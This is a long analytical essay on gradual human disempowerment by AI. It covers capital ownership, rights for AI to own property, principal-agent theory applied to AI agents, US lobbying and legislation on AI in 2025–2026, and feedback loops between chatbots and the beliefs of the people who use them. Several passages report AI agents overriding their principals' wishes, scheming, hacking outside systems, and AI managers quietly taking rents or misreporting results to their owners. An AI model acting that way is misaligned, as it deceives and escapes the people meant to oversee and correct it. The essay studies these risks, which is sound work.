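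The paper gives two reasons. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them, so honest advice might not be enough. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI can do anything after that. Each leader who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would put pressure on the others to do the same.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view, in which AI companies and governments come to prefer systems that flatter them and justify their choices, until nobody has an honest adviser left. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because leaders would have strong reasons to want the truth. He also thought a gradual problem could wait, since people would understand it better once it had begun and could use AI to help solve it. Waiting is riskier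 for ordinary citizens than for leaders, because citizens would meanwhile be losing their power to insist on a solution.

The evidence from oil supports Davidson's view of who gains. Where oil has freed a government from depending on its people, the rulers and their allies have usually kept control of the money. But oil can't advise a president or command an army, so we can't tell from these countries whether rulers would keep control of AI. Their rulers also depend on other people. Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle with the help of soldiers. A ruler with an army of machines that obeyed only him would have much less to fear from a coup.

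## Whether owning shares would keep people in charge

The most common answer to fears of lock-in is that people may lose their wages but will still own the machines, and owners receive the profits and choose the managers. Citizens of an oil state depend on their rulers partly because the state owns the oil. If people owned the AI economy, they would have a claim on its income that didn't depend on a ruler's goodwill.

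Kulveit and colleagues base their economic argument on the loss of wages. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The two figures overlap because people spend most of what they earn. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, people who live on wages would lose their income and stop most of their spending. Firms would then produce for whoever still had money, possibly governments, other firms or a few rich owners.

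The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking part of the economy but may be richer than anyone is today. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford what they need. If the economy grows 100-fold while people's share of it falls from 100 percent to 5, they are five times as rich as before, but the rest of the economy can outbid them 19 to 1. That matters for things whose supply doesn't grow with the economy, such as farmland. If everyone bids for farmland in proportion to their income, people get 5 percent of it, which might not feed them. So relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment.

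Tom Davidson thought this argument skipped a step. He pointed out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that income doesn't disappear when wages do. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax those earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to be skilled investors, because their own AI systems could invest for them.

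Davidson also did not see why competition would favour AI systems that own things. A person who lets an AI make as much money as it can, without oversight, competes just as well as an AI that keeps the money. Christiano had told Critch something similar about aligned firms. Davidson accepted that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so his argument gives more reason to expect humanity as a whole to keep its share of income than to expect most people to keep theirs.

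### Ninety percent of the capital

Suppose people hold 90 percent of all capital, and AI systems that answer to nobody hold the other 10 percent. All capital earns 10 percent a year. People spend 2 points of that and reinvest 8, while the AI systems reinvest everything. People start with nine times as much, and the two holdings are equal after *t* years, when

(1.10/1.08)^*t* = 9, which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 120.

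People's own capital grows about 10,000-fold in those 120 years, so they would have little reason to feel poor while losing control of half the economy.

Faster growth doesn't always speed this up. The table gives the number of years until people's share falls to half.

| Yearly return on capital | People spend 2 points every year | People spend a fifth of their return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 114 | 230 |
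| 10% | 120 | 120 |
| 20% | 131 | 65 |
| 50% | 164 | 32 |

A boom greatly shortens the time if people's spending keeps up with their income, but slightly lengthens it if they spend the same fraction of their wealth however fast it grows.

A modest tax of 20 percent on the AI systems' income would stop the process by cutting their growth to 8 percent a year. People's share would hold at 90 percent, even if people spent all the revenue. Davidson's 50 percent tax would cut the AI systems' share from 10 percent to 5 percent in about 27 years. Both results assume that a government can find the income and collect the tax.

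The example also depends on some capital being outside human control from the start. If people start with all the capital and AI systems cannot acquire any, people still own 100 percent after 120 years, however much they spend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar dual economy, in which AI systems respect human property and both sides accumulate capital. The human economy's share gradually vanishes there too. Davidson objects that nobody has explained how the AI side of such an economy would get started.

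### What happened to the aristocrats

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) used the example of Europe's landed aristocracy to explain why owning capital would not keep people in charge. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. Industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed certain to end up owning the factories. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in many countries that had no political revolution.

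Land had stopped being the most valuable kind of capital. Many industrialists started with a small loan for one mine or factory and then reinvested their profits, so they didn't need to sell stakes to aristocrats. Aristocrats couldn't have bought a share of everything anyway, because much of the growth came from firms that were new or didn't exist yet. Millidge saw the same problem for anyone who hopes to live off an index fund, which holds established companies and misses most startups.

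Landlords also had trouble charging industrialists what the land was worth to them. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent to take nearly everything above his living costs. But they knew far less than a manufacturer about what a factory on the same field would earn. If the landlord asked for 100 and the factory made 500, the manufacturer kept 400. Millidge expected independent AI agents to gain in the same way when people own all the capital but don't understand the new businesses.

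Even small losses add up. If people lose 1 percent of their share to AI systems in each round of investment, they have half their original share after 69 rounds. Millidge thought that the old owners in past revolutions had probably kept less than half of the new value. Keeping half in each round would leave people with about 6 percent of their original share after four rounds. But these calculations assume that people recover none of what they lose. If they lose 1 percent of their share each round and recover 4 percent of the AI systems' share through taxes or competition, their share settles at 80 percent of the total.

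Some readers of the essay's LessWrong version objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this overlooks the families who dropped out of the nobility. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants can be living on rent from land. Neither side had figures for what became of a typical aristocratic family.

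Another reader raised a more serious difficulty, which is that the aristocrats had to deal with self-interested industrialists. If the aristocrats had owned 60 percent of the capital, and 60 percent of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer, they would probably have kept their share. People with well-aligned AI systems would be in that position, and their systems could give them as much information about the new businesses as any rival AI had.

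The people who replaced the aristocrats could also own property, which the law doesn't allow AI systems to do. So the history may be a better guide to which people will own the AI economy than to whether people will. Even that is in dispute. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI able to replace labour would entrench those who already hold power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.)

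The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, noted that Americans couldn't buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI through a common kind of retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could buy one. One of Davidson's critics cited this kind of restriction as evidence that people would fall behind AI systems. Another commenter replied that such rules bar AI systems at least as firmly as they bar people, so they mainly help people with access to such investments pull ahead of everyone else.

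Millidge conceded that companies have little direct reason to build agents that act independently of human goals, because agents that follow instructions are more useful. A reader doubted this, since an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who can't. But an AI doesn't need to be independent to carry out long plans. For example, it could run a ten-year building project for its owner without owning any of the property itself.

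### Whether an AI could own anything

The simplest way for people to lose ownership of capital would be for the law to let AI systems keep what they earn. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen early enough to matter. The commenter argued that no powerful society would give highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it was fairly confident that they shared human values. It might let AI run whole companies, but people would still own the surplus. Another commenter added that owners would resist such rights because an AI that keeps its earnings costs more than one that doesn't.

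One of the paper's authors agreed about the law but disagreed about what would happen in practice. The author argued that competition would push people to hand over decisions to AI, including where to invest, and that people would find it hard to oversee the results. The author expected this safeguard to be the first to break down.

Kulveit gave an example that doesn't depend on AI systems having rights or disobeying people. A rich donor sets up a foundation to advance science and has AI systems run it, because human trustees might betray its mission. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests whatever they earn, and it carries on even if the donor later has second thoughts. Its AI systems do exactly what the donor asked, but no living person receives its income or can redirect it. The 120-year example depends on capital of this kind. A law that gave human trustees the power to change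 a foundation's purpose would prevent this, but only in countries that passed and enforced it.

Some people want AI systems to own property. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, discussed his case for this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AI workers would help bring about better economic outcomes. A reader of *AI rights for human safety* asked whether capable AI systems with such rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

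Comparative advantage can give people work even if AI does every job better. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or teach 100 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The AI gives up ten reports for each lesson it teaches, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person teaches. But in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit pointed out that this reasoning assumes an AI can't do two things at once. If running a second copy costs 10 cents an hour, that copy can teach 100 lessons for 10 cents, and nobody has reason to pay a person more than a tenth of a cent per lesson. The theory would still be true, but people couldn't live on the wage, let alone save enough from it to keep their share of the economy.

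The legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that autonomous AI systems should have a clear owner, because things without a known owner are hard to sell, invite fraud and are often neglected. *How to Count AIs*, also a legal paper, proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, the A-corp, and responds to the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues in part that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could redistribute them to people who lose their jobs.

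### What a share certificate depends on

A share in a company is worth something only if someone will enforce the owner's rights. Kulveit wrote that a property right is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company, and ultimately depends on the state's willingness and ability to use force. Taxing AI systems also depends on the state. If governments stop needing their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the protection for people's shares could weaken just when those shares become their only source of income.

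Davidson asked why this would be different from today, when property already depends completely on the state. A commenter answered with the case of a pensioner. A worker whose savings are stolen can keep earning, but a pensioner whose pension is stolen may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. That wouldn't make theft more likely, but losing their property even once could leave people with nothing to live on.

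Kulveit complained more broadly that economists who model a world with AGI often assume stable property rights without saying so. If a forecast depends on ten such assumptions, each with an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. But courts and property rights tend to survive or fail together, so the real chance is probably higher.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) ranked several schemes for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people. A basic income gives the least, because people receive cash and can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can also vote at shareholders' meetings and collect dividends from companies that move abroad. Under universal basic capital, each person holds the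 shares directly. Under the scheme that gives the most control, each person would own particular machines and a switch that could turn them off. Trammell and Ho admit that the switches might sound cartoonish and would be risky, but people who could use them would regain something like the power to strike.

They also warn against too much fatalism about the weaker schemes. Nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose work it doesn't much value, above all the elderly, and such transfers could continue indefinitely. This is a fair point, but these countries still need most of their other citizens to work. The elderly also vote, and many have children who work and pay taxes.

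### Whether owners control their agents

People could keep every share and still not get what they want from the AI systems that manage their companies. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, pays an agent, such as a chief executive, to act for them but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may be able to use this to earn an agency rent, which is the amount they get beyond what the job would otherwise pay.

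In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent research to argue against Christiano's "What failure looks like". He read it as predicting that more capable AI agents would take so much more for themselves that people would end up far worse off. He thought it more plausible that the amount agents take would grow roughly in line with the business. An owner who makes $1 million and loses $50,000 to agents would then make $2 million and lose $100,000, and would still be better off. Principal-agent research has found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but it has not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically predict modest losses.

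Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose ministers to run the kingdom. He saw no obvious reason why the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and suspected the child would do better. In his view, anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to show why.

Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that agents betray their principals as fully as they can when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can catch and punish a dishonest AI. Courts and jealous nobles can keep a young monarch's clever minister honest, but the monarch would be much less safe if the minister also ran the courts.

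Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the research to find out who was right. They asked Christiano whether his story required unusually high rents, and he said it didn't. In his story, AI systems would take ordinary rents, and the main loss would come later, when those rents had given them more influence over the future than people had. Principal-agent research measures how much an agent can take but doesn't study what the agent does with it. For example, if an agent saved up her pay, bought a gun and shot her employer, the shooting wouldn't count as an agency rent.

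Ordinary rents could supply the outside capital that Davidson found missing. Suppose people own everything at the start, capital earns 10 percent a year, and people again spend 2 percentage points of that. If AI managers keep 1 percent of what people's capital earns and reinvest it all, people's share falls to half in about 160 years. If they keep 10 percent, it takes about 50 years. If they keep nothing, people's share does not fall. The outcome also depends on whether an AI can hold on to the rents. An operator who switches a system off after each task and audits its accounts leaves it little chance to save.

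Carlier and Davidson couldn't say how large the rents would be. Complex tasks and poor monitoring tend to raise them. Competition lowers them, and companies can copy an AI far more easily than they can train another human expert. Existing models help little because their results often change completely when an assumption changes. They also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

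In the comments, Hanson objected that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim. He had said only that the burden of argument lay with those who expected AI to be different, not that the research strongly ruled it out. He also thought people could criticize any theory for being sensitive to its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson did not object to building new models of AI agents, and they thought such models could show how large the rents might be. But they thought models couldn't settle whether an owner would fail to foresee some disastrous action, since the modeller has to assume the answer.

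They also argued that people would soon stop using AI systems that broke their agreements. A commenter found this plausible but far from certain. The argument holds for a fraud that owners notice within a month, but it is weaker when the AI also writes the reports owners rely on, as in Christiano's story of the sensors.

Researchers have since begun to study AI agents in these terms. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' wishes in a simple online shopping task. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a real example of the problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, fits the economists' framework well because it combines hidden information with conflicting aims.

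Carlier and Davidson suggested studying the security of kings and presidents as well as economics. A bodyguard can accept fair pay and extract no rents for twenty years, and still kill the ruler he protects. They thought researchers should find out what made such betrayals more likely and how rulers had guarded against them.

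## Lobbying over American AI law in 2025 and 2026

Taxes on AI systems, rights for shareholders and rules for foundations protect people only if legislators pass them and governments enforce them. Regulatory capture, the second of Clarke's mechanisms, could prevent both. In 2025 and 2026 Congress repeatedly debated AI laws, while AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence the outcome.

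The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, though many people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back rival products or fixing prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

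Industries can get such favours because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across everyone. Suppose a rule is worth $2 billion a year to five companies and costs 130 million households $2.6 billion. Each company gains $400 million, so it would be willing to spend $100 million to keep the rule. Each household loses $20. Anyone who took a day off work to fight the rule would lose more than that in wages, and would get the $20 back anyway if other people fought it and won.

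The fear is that AI companies will spend money on politics to win policies that protect their profits, then put some of those profits back into politics. Suppose they put 2 percent of any extra profit into politics. If each dollar they spend there earns them $60, then $100 million brings in $6 billion, and 2 percent of that is $120 million for the next round. The round after that is $144 million. If each dollar earns only $20, the spending shrinks from $100 million to $40 million and then to $16 million. In this example, spending grows only if each dollar earns more than $50, so opponents can stop the growth by lowering the return, even if they can't match the spending.

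### Money against state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these state laws. At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort in the Senate. A writer at Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, complained that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the moratorium had failed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

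The companies kept lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta spent $5.8 million, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. These sums cover everything the companies lobby about, including export controls on chips, so the companies spent less than this on influencing AI safety law.

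Much more money went into elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in the contest over AI law was Leading the Future, whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Transformer reported that the group had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries of 2026. The group aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

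But the industry was divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which raises money for the AI safety side, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported. The largest published total comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics. It counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, nearly 19 times what the four companies spent on lobbying in that quarter of 2025. The total includes money from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation.

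The White House also sided with the industry on state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The same week, Transformer reported that New York's governor had gutted the RAISE Act, the state's bill on advanced AI. Leading the Future had already named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Even so, by October 2026 New York, California and Illinois had all passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish safety information and report incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI.

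### A summer of bills

In June 2026 a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, circulated a draft federal law that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They turned it into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would replace state rules with federal ones. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on frontier AI transparency, audits or incident reports.

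The FRONTIER Act doesn't look like the kind of rule that keeps out newcomers, which Stigler would have expected established companies to want. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its strictest duties applied only to companies with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A startup would face far lighter ones. The benefit to established companies was that they would escape the state laws.

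On the same day, other members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models after a hack by an OpenAI model, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow down automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides said that a bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves was a response to their statement.

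By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, one member wanted a kill switch, another a safety law and a third a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter alongside AI safety groups (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In Stigler's theory, the people these groups represent have too little at stake to organise. But existing organisations had already brought their members together, and the summer's incidents gave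 them a reason to act on AI.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company that broke such a promise would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but a court could not enforce it.

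### Anthropic's draft and the midterms

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it required outside evaluators to assess AI companies and overrode state laws on frontier AI. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm that stopping the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead.

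In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) saw the draft bill as a case of business interests winning over safety. He acknowledged that it was better than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

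A company that helps write the law it will have to obey is close to what Stigler described. But Anthropic may also have wanted judges to check the administration's power over it, because the Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The draft can't show which motive mattered more. Critics attacked it at once, and within days the company had promised changes.

By late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including their biggest bet of the general election, a candidate in South Carolina, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI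 industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First was on the winning side of that contest, but the results don't quite show that AI decided the outcome. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so a group that backed them would have done badly even if no voter had thought about AI. Hashim (2026), who wants strong regulation and welcomed the result, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

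The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding a single issue. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed. Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026) records that several winning candidates also attacked the industry in their victory speeches. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, told supporters, "I do not work for data centers." Politicians say this sort of thing when they think it will help them, so in at least some places the industry's support had become something to avoid, which can reduce the return on political spending.

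### Three bills and no law

In early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Because Maloy is a Republican, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. The table compares them with the two earlier proposals.

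| Proposal | Who checks the models | How the government can stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed outside evaluators | Commerce Secretary's order, up to 90 days and renewable | Overrides many rules on frontier AI |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Court order | Overrides many rules on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger laws stay |
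| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Refuse approval before release | Stronger laws stay |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger laws stay |

The last column shows the biggest change. In 2025 the industry's allies tried to override state laws without putting much in their place. Eighteen months later, none of the main bills would override a stronger state law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described SAFE as a floor for the states and not a ceiling.

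Yet no binding federal law on frontier AI had passed, and anyone who wants to avoid regulation only has to stop a bill at one of many stages. After the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. The president also keeps his veto, as Revell noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). With the same seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach the two-thirds of each house required to override it.

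Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. That could happen, but people who follow this closely have been wrong before. For example, Transformer complained about losing every fight a day before its side won that year's biggest one.

Gridlock also hurt the industry, because the companies needed Congress to pass a law to get rid of the state laws. They failed several times to get that law, the one they most wanted from Congress, so the record up to December 2026 doesn't look like capture of the whole system. Delay did keep them free of federal rules they might have disliked, but it's hard to say how much of it their money bought, since Congress is slow on most subjects. One bad election doesn't end the loop, either. In their newsletter, Hashim, Irwin and Ford expect spending on AI in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what was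 spent in the midterms.

### Whether people will push back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of fight. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although people respond to how they expect a technology to affect them and can organise to slow or redirect it.

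Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". He also expects countries to diverge, and doubts that one process would disempower people everywhere at the same speed. The European Union's stronger protections for workers, for example, might soften the shock there.

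The events of 2026 support him on the main point. Resistance appeared early, came from several directions and went beyond speeches. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American capacity. If they did, public anger over AI would directly slow AI's growth.

It's less clear that resistance changes the final outcome. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry and who would defend it against its opponents. That bloc would grow as the industry did.

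Jedlička's charge is slightly too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the economy, the state and culture might correct one another. The events of 2026 are also consistent with their argument that people lose influence once governments stop needing their citizens. The Americans who voted against data centres in November were still working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Their success shows that people can push back now, but it is little evidence of whether they could do so after most of them had lost their jobs. Jedlička also thinks Kulveit and colleagues assume too quickly that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolt, but nothing in 2026 tested that.

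### Warning shots

Davidson's argument that a gradual problem can wait depends not only on resistance but also on people noticing the problem and acting in time. Clarke had doubts about both noticing and acting. He wrote that if AI advances too fast, the first "warning shot", an early failure that alerts people to a larger danger, may be the disaster itself, while if it advances too slowly, the warnings may never come or people may ignore them. He thought countries would have been more likely to act together on climate change if its effects had shown up sooner. On balance he suspected that fast change was worse, because institutions act slowly even when people are alarmed.

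After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, members of Congress wrote bills within weeks. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and could not make the same mistake again.

The response was still slow compared with the technology. By 4 December, 134 days after the House kill switch bill appeared, no binding law had passed. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law on 1 March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, more than two years after the hack. One of them is a power to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder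 of Anthropic, thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027, which would be before that power took effect.

A slower change would leave Congress more time. In the earlier example, AI-run firms that grow 20 percent a year take about 15 years to go from half of all output to 90 percent, and even at 40 percent a year they take seven. As Davidson supposed, a legislature that takes two years to act could respond in time if it recognised the problem when the firms reached half of output.

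Slow changes may not trigger the safeguards that lawmakers are drafting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hack could meet that definition, but a gradual loss of jobs, tax revenue or political influence would not, however large, because it would not be a single incident.

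Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026) is about this preference for visible emergencies. Sahoo imagines AI systems that choose what gets public attention and favour whatever is urgent and upsetting. Governments keep moving money and staff from prevention to the latest crisis. Experts on long-term risks leave or get reassigned, until nobody in government can judge what the AI systems recommend. The systems then go on applying the values people gave them decades earlier, even though people's values have changed.

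In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as ways to contest an AI's decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures describe an imagined future, not a real government, so the mechanism behind them is more useful than the dates. Sahoo expects crises to take attention away from prevention. The events of 2026 partly contradict this, because the summer's hacks gave prevention its best chance in years. The SAFE AI Act would limit the pace of development to address a danger that has mostly not happened yet, but those limits reached Congress because smaller dangers had already occurred.

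Sahoo proposes setting prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change, barring AI from making some decisions for people, and limiting corporate political speech. Such limits would be very difficult to impose in the United States, where the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling protects companies' spending on elections.

Clarke suggested, more modestly, that researchers describe the early warnings of a slow failure in advance, so that institutions would be ready to act on them. One candidate is the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies, which Drago and Laine proposed to track. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required annual reports to Congress on the market for AI auditors, but not on whether the government was coming to depend on AI companies for revenue.

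## Chatbots and public opinion

The Americans who pushed back against AI in 2026 had specific things to object to, such as hacked computer systems and plans for new data centres. If people lose influence slowly, they may have nothing as specific to object to. They would have to notice and agree that something was wrong while most of the official evidence suggested that life was getting better.

Clarke called this mechanism genuine ambiguity. The figures would look good because AI systems were working to raise them, and Christiano's *What failure looks like* lists appearing prosperous among the goals the whole system would be optimising. Such figures would be a less reliable guide to how people were really doing, just as New York's crime figures became less informative once commanders' careers depended on them.

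Clarke added that things we can measure are easier to argue about. That would favour people who defended the new arrangement over critics who only felt that something was wrong.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether life has improved. Suppose the things we measure improve by 4 percent a year and the things we don't measure get worse by 5 percent. If both start at 100, after ten years the measured things are at 148 and the unmeasured ones at 60. Someone who gives the measured things 60 percent of the weight gets an average of 113 and thinks life has improved. Someone who gives them 40 percent gets 95 and thinks it has got worse. More statistics would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what is important.

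Such disagreement makes a collective action problem harder to solve, because few people will make sacrifices to fix something they don't think is broken. Clarke expected AI to make this worse by spreading misinformation, which could split the attention of people trying to work out what had gone wrong even if it convinced no one.

### How a shared mistake could last

People learn from chatbots, and companies train chatbots on what people write and which answers they prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether this loop could make a false belief permanent even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

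In their model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a measurement, which is right on average but imprecise. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and sends back the result, and each person combines that with their own measurements. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. So they count their own evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence to the AI, which sends it back to them.

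Write *N* for the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ for the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ for the weight people give the AI's. A weight of 1 means full trust. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies old confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

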